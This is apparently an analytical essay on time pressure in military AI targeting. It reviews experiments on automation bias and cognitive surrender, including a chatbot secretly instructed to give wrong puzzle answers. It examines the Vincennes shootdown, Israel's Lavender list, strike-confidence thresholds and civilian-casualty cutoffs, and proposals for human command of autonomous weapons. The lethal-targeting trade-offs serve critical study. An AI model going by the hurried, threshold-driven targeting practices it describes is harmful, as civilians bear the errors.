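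The three years between the surveys are another possible cause. Chatbots became widespread in that time, and many people saw them make confident mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and because most people's knowledge of AI has probably changed little. That argument seems hasty, since the experiment measures trust in AI advice as well as skill at recognising aircraft. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. Students at a civilian university in 2025 might have answered more like the cadets.

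More encouragingly, the cadets paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested. By the paper's way of counting, they switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6 per cent after advice from one still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference to them. The public responded almost identically to all four kinds of adviser. If officers behave like the cadets, a targeting screen should show how well the software has performed in similar terrain and weather.

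Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of rounds for both groups, but this probably overstates how often people rejected correct advice. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so aversion in 45 per cent of all rounds would mean that people rejected nearly nine-tenths of its correct advice. The figure seems to include people who had already given the correct answer and so had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

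The experiment didn't measure errors of omission, and the paper gives no result for the time limit by itself. The paper shows how two groups behaved when they had seconds to decide, but not whether they would have done better with a minute.

### Thirty seconds and a wrong answer

In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, Gupta (2026) reports that a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it. The result comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* by Shaw and Nave (2026), two University of Pennsylvania researchers who use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

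Shaw and Nave gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on the now outdated GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation.

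In the experiment on time pressure, 228 people had 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 had no limit. Everyone also answered one puzzle without the chatbot, and the limit cut the share who got it right from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. So the limit made thinking harder. But it didn't make people who consulted the chatbot more likely to follow its wrong answers, which they did 74.6 per cent of the time without a limit and 72.3 per cent with one.

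The tripling comes from a different calculation, which combines all three of Shaw and Nave's experiments. It covers the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. The figures without time pressure are approximate.

| What people did with a wrong answer | Without time pressure | With 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it | 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and found the right answer | 18% | 6% |
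| Rejected it but gave another wrong answer | 6% | 14% |

The odds compare the top two rows. Without time pressure, about 4 people accepted the wrong answer for each person who corrected it. With a 30-second limit, about 13 did, roughly three times as many. The share who accepted the wrong answer hardly changed, but people who doubted the chatbot were less often able to work out the right one. The estimated tripling is very imprecise, with a confidence interval running from almost no change to a nearly tenfold increase.

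A reviewer can often reject a proposed strike without knowing the right answer. An officer who suspects that a barracks is really a school can hold the strike without finding out which school it is. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who rejected the chatbot's answer had to supply another one. Their result therefore applies better to decisions that can't wait, such as choosing another route for a convoy under fire, than to strikes on fixed buildings. Holding a strike is risky, though, if the target is a rocket launcher about to fire.

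The same experiment gives a reason to use software when time is short. Under the 30-second limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3 per cent of puzzles right when its answer was correct and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. The group scored 32.6 per cent without it. At those rates, the chatbot would have needed to be right only about 35 per cent of the time for its users to do as well as they did without it. With no time limit, it would have needed to be right about 44 per cent of the time. These estimates are rough because people chose whether to use the chatbot, but they show why a hurried staff might sensibly rely on software that a staff with more time would reject.

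In another experiment, Shaw and Nave reduced the harm by paying some people for correct answers and telling them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These people rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the group without payment or feedback. Targeting officers already have strong reasons to be right, but they seldom get feedback so quickly, as the slow assessment of the Minab strike shows.

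### Other experiments on haste

Wrong advice can mislead experts too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathologists and other pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Each time, they had a time limit for half the images. In about 7 per cent of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. This didn't happen more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger because the experts moved further towards the AI's estimate. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

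Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether haste makes people rely more on automation. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, by Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), cites two of these studies. In one, from 2022, Rieger and Manzey gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen luggage X-rays. People did worse with less time, whether or not they had a decision aid. In the other, from 2024, Tatasciore and Loft had people assign uncrewed vehicles to missions with automated advice. Participants noticed fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

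Part of the disagreement may come from the effort needed to use the advice. A number beside an image saves a hurried pathologist some counting, but a hurried screener may ignore a warning that takes time to read and compare with an X-ray. People's confidence in what they see also matters. Australian researchers had people decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with and without software that analysed the images. According to *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, the software made no significant difference in simple situations where people were confident of what they saw.

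Most of these limits are much shorter than the time a targeting team would have. Even a lone reviewer with 86 seconds has almost three times as long as Shaw and Nave's participants, and each of the twenty teams has nearly sixty times as long. But a target takes much longer to check than a puzzle, so the time available should be compared with the time a proper check needs. Twenty-nine minutes is plenty to confirm that a site is still a runway, but far too little to find out who now lives in a former barracks. No experiment described here tests a team that has half an hour for a job that needs three hours.

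### Moral weighing against the clock

A more serious limit of this evidence is that nearly all these experiments used questions with correct answers, such as whether an aircraft was hostile or how much a ball cost. Even in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, where students flew simulated drone missions and saw each image for 650 milliseconds, every destination held either enemies or civilian allies. Such tasks test perception and reasoning, but they don't show how haste affects an officer who has correctly identified a target and must decide whether it is worth 15 civilian lives.

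Salatino and colleagues come closest to testing that. They asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to act as drone pilots and decide whether to attack. In some scenarios the choice was obvious because there were enemies and no civilians, or no enemies at all. In the morally difficult ones, attacking would kill enemies but put civilians or infrastructure at risk, and holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI recommendation.

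Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the cases that clearly favoured attack, 2 per cent of those that clearly favoured holding back and 60 per cent of the difficult ones. The paper reports no effect of time or AI advice on how often they attacked. This is weak evidence that haste does no harm, because the sample was small and an attack rate can stay at 60 per cent while the decisions get worse. Participants with less time could have bombed just as many villages but chosen them less well. To detect that, researchers would need to check whether people with 4 seconds still attacked less often as the number of civilians rose.

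The AI and the shorter time limit each made participants feel slightly less responsible. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 75.2 without the AI to 69.1 with it, and from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with 4. Time pressure had a somewhat larger effect in the difficult cases. Even so, an officer who feels slightly less responsible may be just as careful. Salatino and colleagues suggest that time pressure may lead to over-reliance on automation, but they don't report how often participants followed the AI, so their results can't confirm this.

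The supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on the same subject, describes how its researchers found scenarios with no clear answer. Five experienced officers rated 128 situations and judged 55 of them morally demanding. Five more then said whether they would attack in each of the 55. The researchers kept 15 in which at least one officer would have attacked, and the officers chose to attack only 20 per cent of the time. The Brussels experiment also used sets of 15. If the scenarios were the same, its younger participants attacked three times as often as the officers. That would suggest that experience affects these decisions more than the difference between 4 seconds and 15, though it wouldn't show who was right.

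Advice can also change moral choices in studies that report no time limit. In the Brussels team's earlier study, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets worked with either an aggressive or a conservative AI, and its recommendations influenced what they did in the difficult cases. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues studied 62 American cadets who had spent three months working with either a robot assistant or a human one. In an imaginary war, the cadets could then save all the civilians but lose about 6 million lives, save all the soldiers but lose about 4 million, or choose one of three compromises.

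The assistant first advised the cadets to minimise total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their choice. It then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive, even though several cadets wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff also found that AI and human advice had similar effects on moral choices. However, advice to choose the greater good had little effect in Wolff's study, whereas it changed the choices of about half of the cadets.

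Tossell and colleagues always gave the two pieces of advice in the same order, and no group reconsidered without advice, so some of the changes may have had other causes. Still, 16 of the 30 cadets who changed their choice after the first piece of advice returned to their original choice after hearing the other side. A reviewer with 86 seconds may hear only the software's side.

An army could test how much the time matters by adding a software recommendation to the scenarios from the proportionality experiment and giving some officers 86 seconds to respond and others 29 minutes. Researchers could then check whether the hurried officers adopted the software's proposed number more often.

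## Fast decisions in war: Iran Air 655 and the Lavender list

Researchers set the time limits in these experiments, but in war a deadline can come from an approaching enemy or from an army's own plans. On 3 July 1988 the captain of the USS Vincennes had under four minutes to decide whether an aircraft was about to attack his ship. He ordered his crew to shoot it down. The aircraft was Iran Air flight 655, and all 290 people on board died. In Gaza in late 2023, Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds reviewing each man whom a program called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, although most of these men were not about to attack anyone.

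### Seven minutes over the Gulf

The best source on the shootdown of the airliner is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and his superiors General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe added comments. All three were judging their own armed forces, so their verdict on blame deserves some caution. But Fogarty could check the crew's memories against the ship's data tapes, which recorded the flight second by second.

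The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to the ship's weapons. That morning Iranian gunboats had fired on the ship's helicopter, and at 10:13 local time the Vincennes and another American ship opened fire on the boats. Four minutes later, and 27 minutes behind schedule, flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with Iran's air force. The plane climbed steadily, a little over 3 miles from the centreline of a civilian airway 20 nautical miles wide.

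| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude in the Aegis data | On board the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | Just after take-off | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy". A colleague checks the airline timetable. |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 ft | The radio warnings begin. |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 ft | A crewman reports a military transponder code and a possible F-14 fighter. One of the ship's guns jams. |
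| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. One officer calls out that it may be an airliner. |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 ft | The captain, Will Rogers, holds fire. |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Late in this minute, the crew begin to report that the aircraft is descending. |
| 10:24 | 12 | 12,370 ft | Rogers gives the order to fire. |

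Two missiles hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet. It had never descended.

Fogarty calculated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. For most of that time Rogers was directing the gun battle. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the gun that still worked, which threw books and loose equipment off the consoles. Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

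The airliner's crew never answered the warnings. They couldn't hear the ones on the military frequency, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the civilian distress channel. The Vincennes's warnings never quoted the airliner's transponder code, which might have told the pilot that the ship was calling him. Only the last warning on the civilian channel, from a third American ship, the USS Sides, quoted the code.

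### What Aegis displayed

The investigation doesn't support Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The system had data showing a civilian transponder code and a steady climb. Both pointed towards an airliner, but neither was conclusive, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent civilian codes and followed civilian airways.

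The crew therefore had no recommendation to reject, so "algorithm aversion" does not describe what they did. Kahn and colleagues are right that the data were more accurate than the crew's reading of them. Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the system's data, he might not have fired.

The false report of an F-14 came from trusting an instrument too much, which is closer to automation bias than to aversion. The crewman who made the report was using a separate device that read transponder codes from one chosen area at a time and didn't follow moving aircraft automatically. He left it pointing at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had taken off. A military aircraft on the ground there probably sent the code, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried the signal to the ship.

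The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Fogarty suggested, among other explanations, that a crewman called out the shrinking distance and others took it for altitude, since "fifteen, fourteen, thirteen" could mean miles or thousands of feet. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist thought that stress had led the crewman to fit new information to the attack he already expected, which they called "scenario fulfilment". The captain's air-warfare adviser had a screen that would have shown that the aircraft was climbing, but he passed the report on without looking. He later said he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. The large displays that the captain watched could not show altitude.

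Several crew members sincerely remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and one said he couldn't get the figure out of his mind. The tapes show that the airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

### Whether better reading would have saved the airliner

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much these mistakes mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that it was decisive. He argued that without the F-14 report, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified, assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

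If Crowe is right, much of the fault lay in the default label. A computer with perfect data might also have fired if its rule was to shoot at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and didn't answer. A rule that spared climbing aircraft would have saved the airliner, though an attacker who learned the rule could exploit it.

The crew also had reasons to expect an attack. In 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, by mistake and killed 37 sailors. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend. In the month before, American ships in the area had challenged 150 contacts by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. But about 1,775 commercial flights crossed the region in a single week, and nearly all passed without a challenge. A sailor judging by the radio challenges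 would therefore expect a fighter, even though an airliner was more likely given all the traffic in the region.

The timetable was even more useful because it listed a flight to Dubai at 9:50 and no other civilian departure from Bandar Abbas until 12:40. An aircraft that took off at 10:17 was therefore quite likely to be the 9:50 running late, but the ship's crew didn't have the few calm seconds needed to work that out.

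Aboard the Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members correctly judged the aircraft to be a regular Iranian passenger flight. The captain decided that it was no threat, partly because its path wouldn't bring it close to his ship and partly because it was emitting no fighter radar signals. He then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. The contrast with the Vincennes suggests that stress made a difference, but the comparison is imperfect because the airliner was flying towards the Vincennes and not towards the Sides.

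People under pressure can also do better than their instruments. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 saw a computer warning of an American missile launch and chose not to alert his superiors. He believed the alarm was false, and he was right. If the crew of the Vincennes had doubted their first impression in the same way, they might have checked the altitude again. The two cases support asking for one more independent piece of evidence if there is time to get it, but they don't support a general rule about whether to trust the person or the machine.

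### The diplomatic aftermath

The crew of the Vincennes first reported that they had shot down an F-14. In a fuller report that evening, they still said the aircraft had been descending and sending a military code. According to Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, American authorities acknowledged a month later that the airliner had been inside the civilian corridor and had not been descending. By then, the US government had already repeated the crew's mistakes in its public defence of the shootdown.

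The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported the Pentagon's decision in August to clear the crew. Crist had sent the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure, but the defence secretary had it withdrawn. Crowe held Iran chiefly responsible, saying it had started the gun battle and then let an airliner fly into it. In 1992 he acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired. This fact, which the published investigation had not disclosed, weakens his argument considerably.

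Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in 1996, when Washington agreed to pay the victims' families about $62 million. The attack may also have helped end Iran's eight-year war with Iraq. Iran accepted a ceasefire two weeks after the shooting-down, and some historians think its leaders took the attack as a sign that the United States was entering the war against them, though Iran was also losing on the battlefield. Nobody on the Vincennes could have forecast that effect, and a ceasefire reached through such a misunderstanding does not make the decision to fire a better one.

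### The Lavender list

Abraham (2024) made Lavender public in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication Local Call. It relies on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people. The officers are unnamed, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts.

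They said that Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise a person's score. The army chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak the list held 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior militants.

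About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that 90 per cent were correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 included about 3,700 people with little or no connection to a militant group. The officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a militant's old phone. Many of these would be men, so checking that the target was male would not catch these errors. The error rate may have been higher at times. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that the army lowered the required score on days when it ran short of targets. By Lavender's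 own scoring, the people this added were less likely to be militants.

Two of the officers said that the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, where it had previously permitted none. For some senior commanders it permitted more than 100. By comparison, the median officer in the proportionality experiment would have accepted 50 deaths to destroy an invading army's main headquarters. These figures are ceilings and don't show how many people died in a typical strike. But a ceiling for each strike doesn't limit total deaths, which also depend on how many names are on the list.

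B. also defended the machine. Everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is close to Arkin's argument for robots without anger. It's a reasonable point about how names get onto a list, but it doesn't explain why nobody needed to check them afterwards, or why the army raised the number of civilians it was willing to kill.

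### What the Israeli military says

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of people the IDF could attack. It also rejected any suggestion of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

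A longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, describes the review procedure. A trained analyst must identify each target independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after considering legal and humanitarian advice. Military gain and civilian harm must be assessed separately for each strike. Neither Lavender nor Habsora, a similar tool for finding buildings, may be the only basis for a target. The statement doesn't give the time analysts spent on each name or the number of names they rejected.

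One part of the denial is hard to accept. Abraham obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the army's intelligence data science centre, a colonel, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and chose a threshold. He stressed that people made the final decisions, but the system he described sounds very much like prediction.

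The rest of the dispute arises partly because the IDF describes its rules while the officers describe what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts "at least partially consonant" and argues that the crucial question is whether anyone analysed a name after the machine first flagged it. A busy unit may skip that analysis even if the rules require it. The Vincennes' tapes could show what its crew had misremembered, but nobody has published comparable records for Lavender.

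### Twenty seconds or five hours

Later reporting complicates the 20-second figure. Dwoskin (2024) interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems for *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post investigation also carried by the NZ Herald. The interviewees said that vetting a recommendation took anywhere from three minutes to five hours.

Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation when they call the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. But Dwoskin's sources also said that the army had reduced the human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the prediction, and at certain times the only check was that the target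 was male, which could easily be done in 20 seconds.

Practice most likely varied between units, weeks and types of target. The standard review was probably longer than twenty seconds, but there is good reason to think that some reviews were about that short. Even if thresholds mattered more than haste, that would not clear the commanders, who chose both the thresholds and how much checking to require.

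Haste also affected the estimates of civilian harm. One soldier told Dwoskin that his unit had to assess about 50 buildings by counting the mobile phones in a district and dividing by its usual population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the program showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. Suppose that 500 of a district's 1,000 residents remain and half of them are children without phones. The program counts 250 phones and shows green, although half the residents remain. The soldier said that phoning residents to ask whether they were home would have been more accurate but much slower.

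### Who set the deadline

Simple arithmetic shows where the pressure came from in each case. On the Vincennes, the time available was

(distance at detection − distance at which the ship had to fire) ÷ closing speed

or (47 − 10) ÷ 5.5 miles a minute, which is just under seven minutes. Crowe explained that Rogers had to act at about 10 miles to leave room for a second shot and to stay out of range of the missiles an Iranian fighter might carry. Rogers couldn't lengthen this time once the aircraft was in the air.

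For Lavender, as in the Iran war, the time available for each name depended on the number of names and the number of people reviewing them, and the army controlled both. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the targeting centre. If 100 were on duty at any moment, they could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names and finished in just over two weeks. At 20 seconds a name, they would have finished in about two hours. In practice the work would have taken longer, because the same soldiers also vetted buildings and not all of them were analysts.

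The officer's description suggests the same thing. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report reveals that Israel used AI to identify thousands of targets* includes the Guardian's version of the testimony, in which the officer spoke of doing "dozens" of these reviews every day. Sixty reviews of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, so unless other work filled the rest of the shift, the officer had time for far more.

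The pressure seems to have come from demand for targets. B. recalled superiors shouting "Bring us more targets". Dwoskin reports that the army ran low on listed targets early in the war and turned to Habsora to keep up the pace of bombing. According to a former chief of staff, analysts produced about 50 new targets a year in Gaza before Habsora, and the system then generated 100 a day.

In Israel's defence, Blaise Misztal, of a Washington institute that promotes American–Israeli security cooperation, told Dwoskin that finding the enemy faster makes a war shorter and reduces casualties. A militant who survives tonight may also kill a soldier next week, so an army may reasonably decide to work quickly. But this argument concerns days and weeks, and doesn't show that anyone had to decide in seconds. It is weakest for the junior men whom one of Abraham's sources called "garbage targets".

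A useful test is to ask what would happen if the decision waited an hour.

| Decision | What sets the deadline | Likely cost of an hour's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at an aircraft or missile approaching a ship | Its speed and range | Perhaps the ship |
| Strike a launcher that is about to fire | The enemy crew | The people its rockets hit |
| Strike a militant who has just come home | How long he stays | Having to find him again |
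| Board a cargo ship in open water | Its distance from port | Usually very little |
| Strike a building on an old target list | The attacker's own plan | Usually none, unless the plan depends on surprise |

Only the first two require a decision in seconds or minutes, and even for those, people can do much of the work earlier. Fogarty recommended routing airliners above 25,000 feet over the Gulf, quoting an aircraft's transponder code in warnings, and considering an altitude display on the captain's screen. None of these would have given Rogers more time, but each would have left him less to work out. People had also chosen, before there was any deadline, to send the ship close to a busy airport during a gun battle.

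The decision to bomb a suspected militant at home depends on whether he belongs to Hamas, whether he is in the house, and who else is there. An analyst can spend a day on the first question before anyone looks for him, because the answer doesn't change from one hour to the next. The answers to the other two may change within minutes. According to Abraham's sources, officers rushed the decision about membership and sometimes didn't check who was in the house. On several occasions, bombs hit a family's home when the intended target wasn't there.

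## Making the moral decision in advance

The usual answer to time pressure is to make the hard choices in advance. Ministers, commanders and lawyers decide what a force may attack and how much harm to civilians it may risk. The software and its operators then work within those limits.

Armed forces already do this with weapons that must react faster than people can, such as the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) reports that forces generally use such weapons only against military objects, and mostly where no civilians are present. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and nearly all have an operator who can intervene. The judgement is easy to make in advance because a missile flying at a warship is always worth shooting down, whereas few people would say that every lorry on a road is worth attacking.

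### The main kinds of limit

Rules of engagement specify when troops may use force and against whom. A government might let a patrol return fire but forbid it to chase the attackers across a border. These rules are a good way to pass political decisions down to a junior officer, though many depend on terms such as "hostile intent", which somebody still has to interpret on the spot.

Forbidden zones are easier for software to apply because a program can quickly check coordinates against a map. The ban on the convoy's corridor was a limit of this kind, and so is a no-strike list. Both depend on accurate records.

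A non-combatant cutoff value determines which commander decides whether to approve a strike, based on how many civilians it will probably kill. With a cutoff of 5, a colonel may approve a strike that will probably kill four civilians, but a general has to consider one that will probably kill six. Referring the strike helps only if the general has time to consider it. Suppose a force attacks 340 targets a day and a fifth of the strikes exceed the cutoff. The general then has 68 strikes to consider, which would take almost 23 hours at 20 minutes each. Whoever sets the cutoff therefore also limits how much attention the general can give each referred strike.

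A required confidence level is the minimum certainty that the software or an analyst must report before a strike. If the level is 90 per cent and the reported figures are accurate, one in ten of the targets that only just qualify will be wrong. But the figures may be inaccurate, since software tested in a desert may be overconfident in a city. The level also protects nobody if commanders lower it whenever they run short of targets, as an Israeli officer said happened with Lavender.

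Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, limits and desired result, and it helps most in situations that nobody foresaw. Suppose a general orders a battalion to open a road by Friday so that aid lorries can reach a besieged town. On Thursday a lieutenant finds the road full of people fleeing the town. No rule covers this, but the lieutenant can see that shelling the road would defeat the purpose of opening it. A limit like this, which has to be inferred from the purpose of the order, would be the hardest kind for a program to apply.

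### Choosing between two settings

Choosing a required confidence level is a moral decision, although it looks like a technical setting. Suppose software watches 1,000 vehicles on a road, of which 50 are hostile. It scores each vehicle and flags those above a threshold. With a low threshold, it catches 90 per cent of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. With a high threshold, it catches 70 per cent and wrongly flags 1 per cent. The figures are invented, and the table rounds them to whole vehicles.

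| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles caught | 45 | 35 |
| Hostile vehicles missed | 5 | 15 |
| Harmless vehicles wrongly flagged | 48 | 10 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are hostile | 49% | 79% |

At the low threshold, more than half of the vehicles the software flags are harmless. A salesman could still truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate, because it classifies about 948 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. Harmless vehicles outnumber hostile ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

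Better engineering could improve the results at both thresholds, but someone would still have to choose a threshold. Lowering it flags 10 more hostile vehicles and 38 more harmless ones. If the force attacks every flagged vehicle, the lower threshold is worthwhile only if missing a hostile vehicle is at least 3.8 times as bad as attacking a harmless one. That might be true if each hostile vehicle is carrying a bomb to a market, but hardly if it is carrying spare parts.

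The low threshold adds 48 vehicles to the list, of which 10 are hostile, so each added vehicle has about a one-in-five chance of being hostile. A commander who would never order a strike on those odds shouldn't choose that threshold, even though about half of the full list is hostile. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't express doubt as a percentage.

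The right threshold can also change while the one in use stays the same. Suppose most of the hostile group leaves, and only 5 of the next 1,000 vehicles are hostile. Lowering the threshold now catches one more hostile vehicle and wrongly flags about 40 more harmless ones. A commander who had accepted about four wrongly flagged vehicles for each extra hostile one would now be accepting 40 without knowing it. Orders should state the trade-off the commander accepts, and somebody should recalculate the threshold when the traffic changes.

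If people review the flagged vehicles before anyone fires, the best threshold depends on how good the reviews are. Suppose careful reviewers clear 80 per cent of the harmless vehicles and mistakenly clear 10 per cent of the hostile ones. At the low threshold, about 41 hostile and 10 harmless vehicles remain on the list. The high threshold without review flags the same number of harmless vehicles but fewer hostile ones. Hurried reviewers who cleared only 20 per cent of the harmless vehicles at the low threshold would leave 38 of them on the list. Careful reviews might take 15 minutes each, or about 23 hours of work for all 93 flagged vehicles, so a commander who chooses the low threshold also needs enough staff to do them.

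### The white van problem

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, would rather not depend on such reviews at all. In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that last-second human overrides are the least trustworthy way to correct a military system's errors.

The essay's main example is a white van. Intelligence has linked a threat to such a van and offers little else. When soldiers or a drone spot one, its colour alone means very little, so they have to go by how it moves, when it appears, how close it is to known threats and whether it behaves unusually for the area. Santoro rejects the common claim that only a human on the spot can read such cues, arguing that if they are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, the person is relying on intuition under stress, which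 is a poor basis for a decision to kill.

Santoro thinks the objection that no model can have enough data, because every battle is different, applies at least as much to people. If a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive records, a tired operator with a few seconds to decide is unlikely to do better.

Any rule for white vans has to balance missed threats against attacks on harmless vans. Santoro argues that this balance belongs in doctrine and rules of engagement, where politically accountable people can set it, because operators under pressure would each set it differently. The spread of answers in the proportionality experiment supports this point. People's job during the fighting would be to watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a gradual change in what it attacks.

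The argument is persuasive for the case Santoro describes, an operator under extreme time pressure who has no more information than the system. It is weaker when the operator knows something the system does not. A soldier who has spent six months in the village may recognise the baker's van. Engineers could in principle add it to the model, but not in time for that day's decision. An operator with ten minutes can also ask a patrol to take a closer look. Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship at the last moment because they asked where the intelligence had come from, a check that applying a threshold would not have included.

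Santoro cites no experiments, and those described earlier had mixed results. The West Point cadets rarely followed wrong advice about aircraft they could see well, but the people solving puzzles usually accepted the chatbot's wrong answers. Late review therefore seems to work best when reviewers can check the matter with their own eyes, which is a reason to give them an independent source of information.

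Monitoring a whole system has its own problems. Suppose the vehicle software usually flags about 45 vehicles in every 1,000, and one morning it flags 90. A person monitoring it would notice the jump but couldn't tell from the count whether the enemy had arrived or the software had gone wrong. Someone would have to find out what the flagged vehicles were, and armies often learn that slowly or never. People are also bad at watching a system that seldom fails, as the Uber crash showed.

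### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues also want people to make their decisions earlier, but they rely more on a commander's intent than on thresholds. They contrast their proposal with "meaningful human control", a phrase that governments and campaigners have used for years without agreeing on a definition. Hepworth and colleagues take it to mean that an operator directly supervises a machine and can intervene. Most definitions also require trained operators, enough time to intervene, a predictable machine and clear accountability.

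Their objection is partly practical. Constant supervision needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam. Waiting for approval also gives up the speed the army bought the machine for.

They propose "meaningful human command" instead, in which a machine operates "autonomously within the bounds of the human commander's intent". The commander decides what the mission is for, how much risk is acceptable and when the machine must report back. The machine works out how to carry out the mission, much as the vehicle in their evacuation story handled its own detour.

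The idea is based on mission command, which goes back to the 19th-century Prussian army and which NATO has adopted as its command philosophy. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and leaves the method to them. Hepworth and colleagues see their idea as a natural extension of this practice, since armies already hold commanders responsible for actions they didn't personally approve.

But mission command was designed for people. In 2020 the analyst Robert Bunker assessed how far its principles could apply to armed robots. Bunker thought machines could accept risk but not take part in mutual trust, and answered "yes and no" on shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four of those answers to "yes", citing recent advances in AI and their own evacuation story. The story illustrates what they mean, but it isn't evidence that a real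 machine would behave that way, because they decided what the vehicle did.

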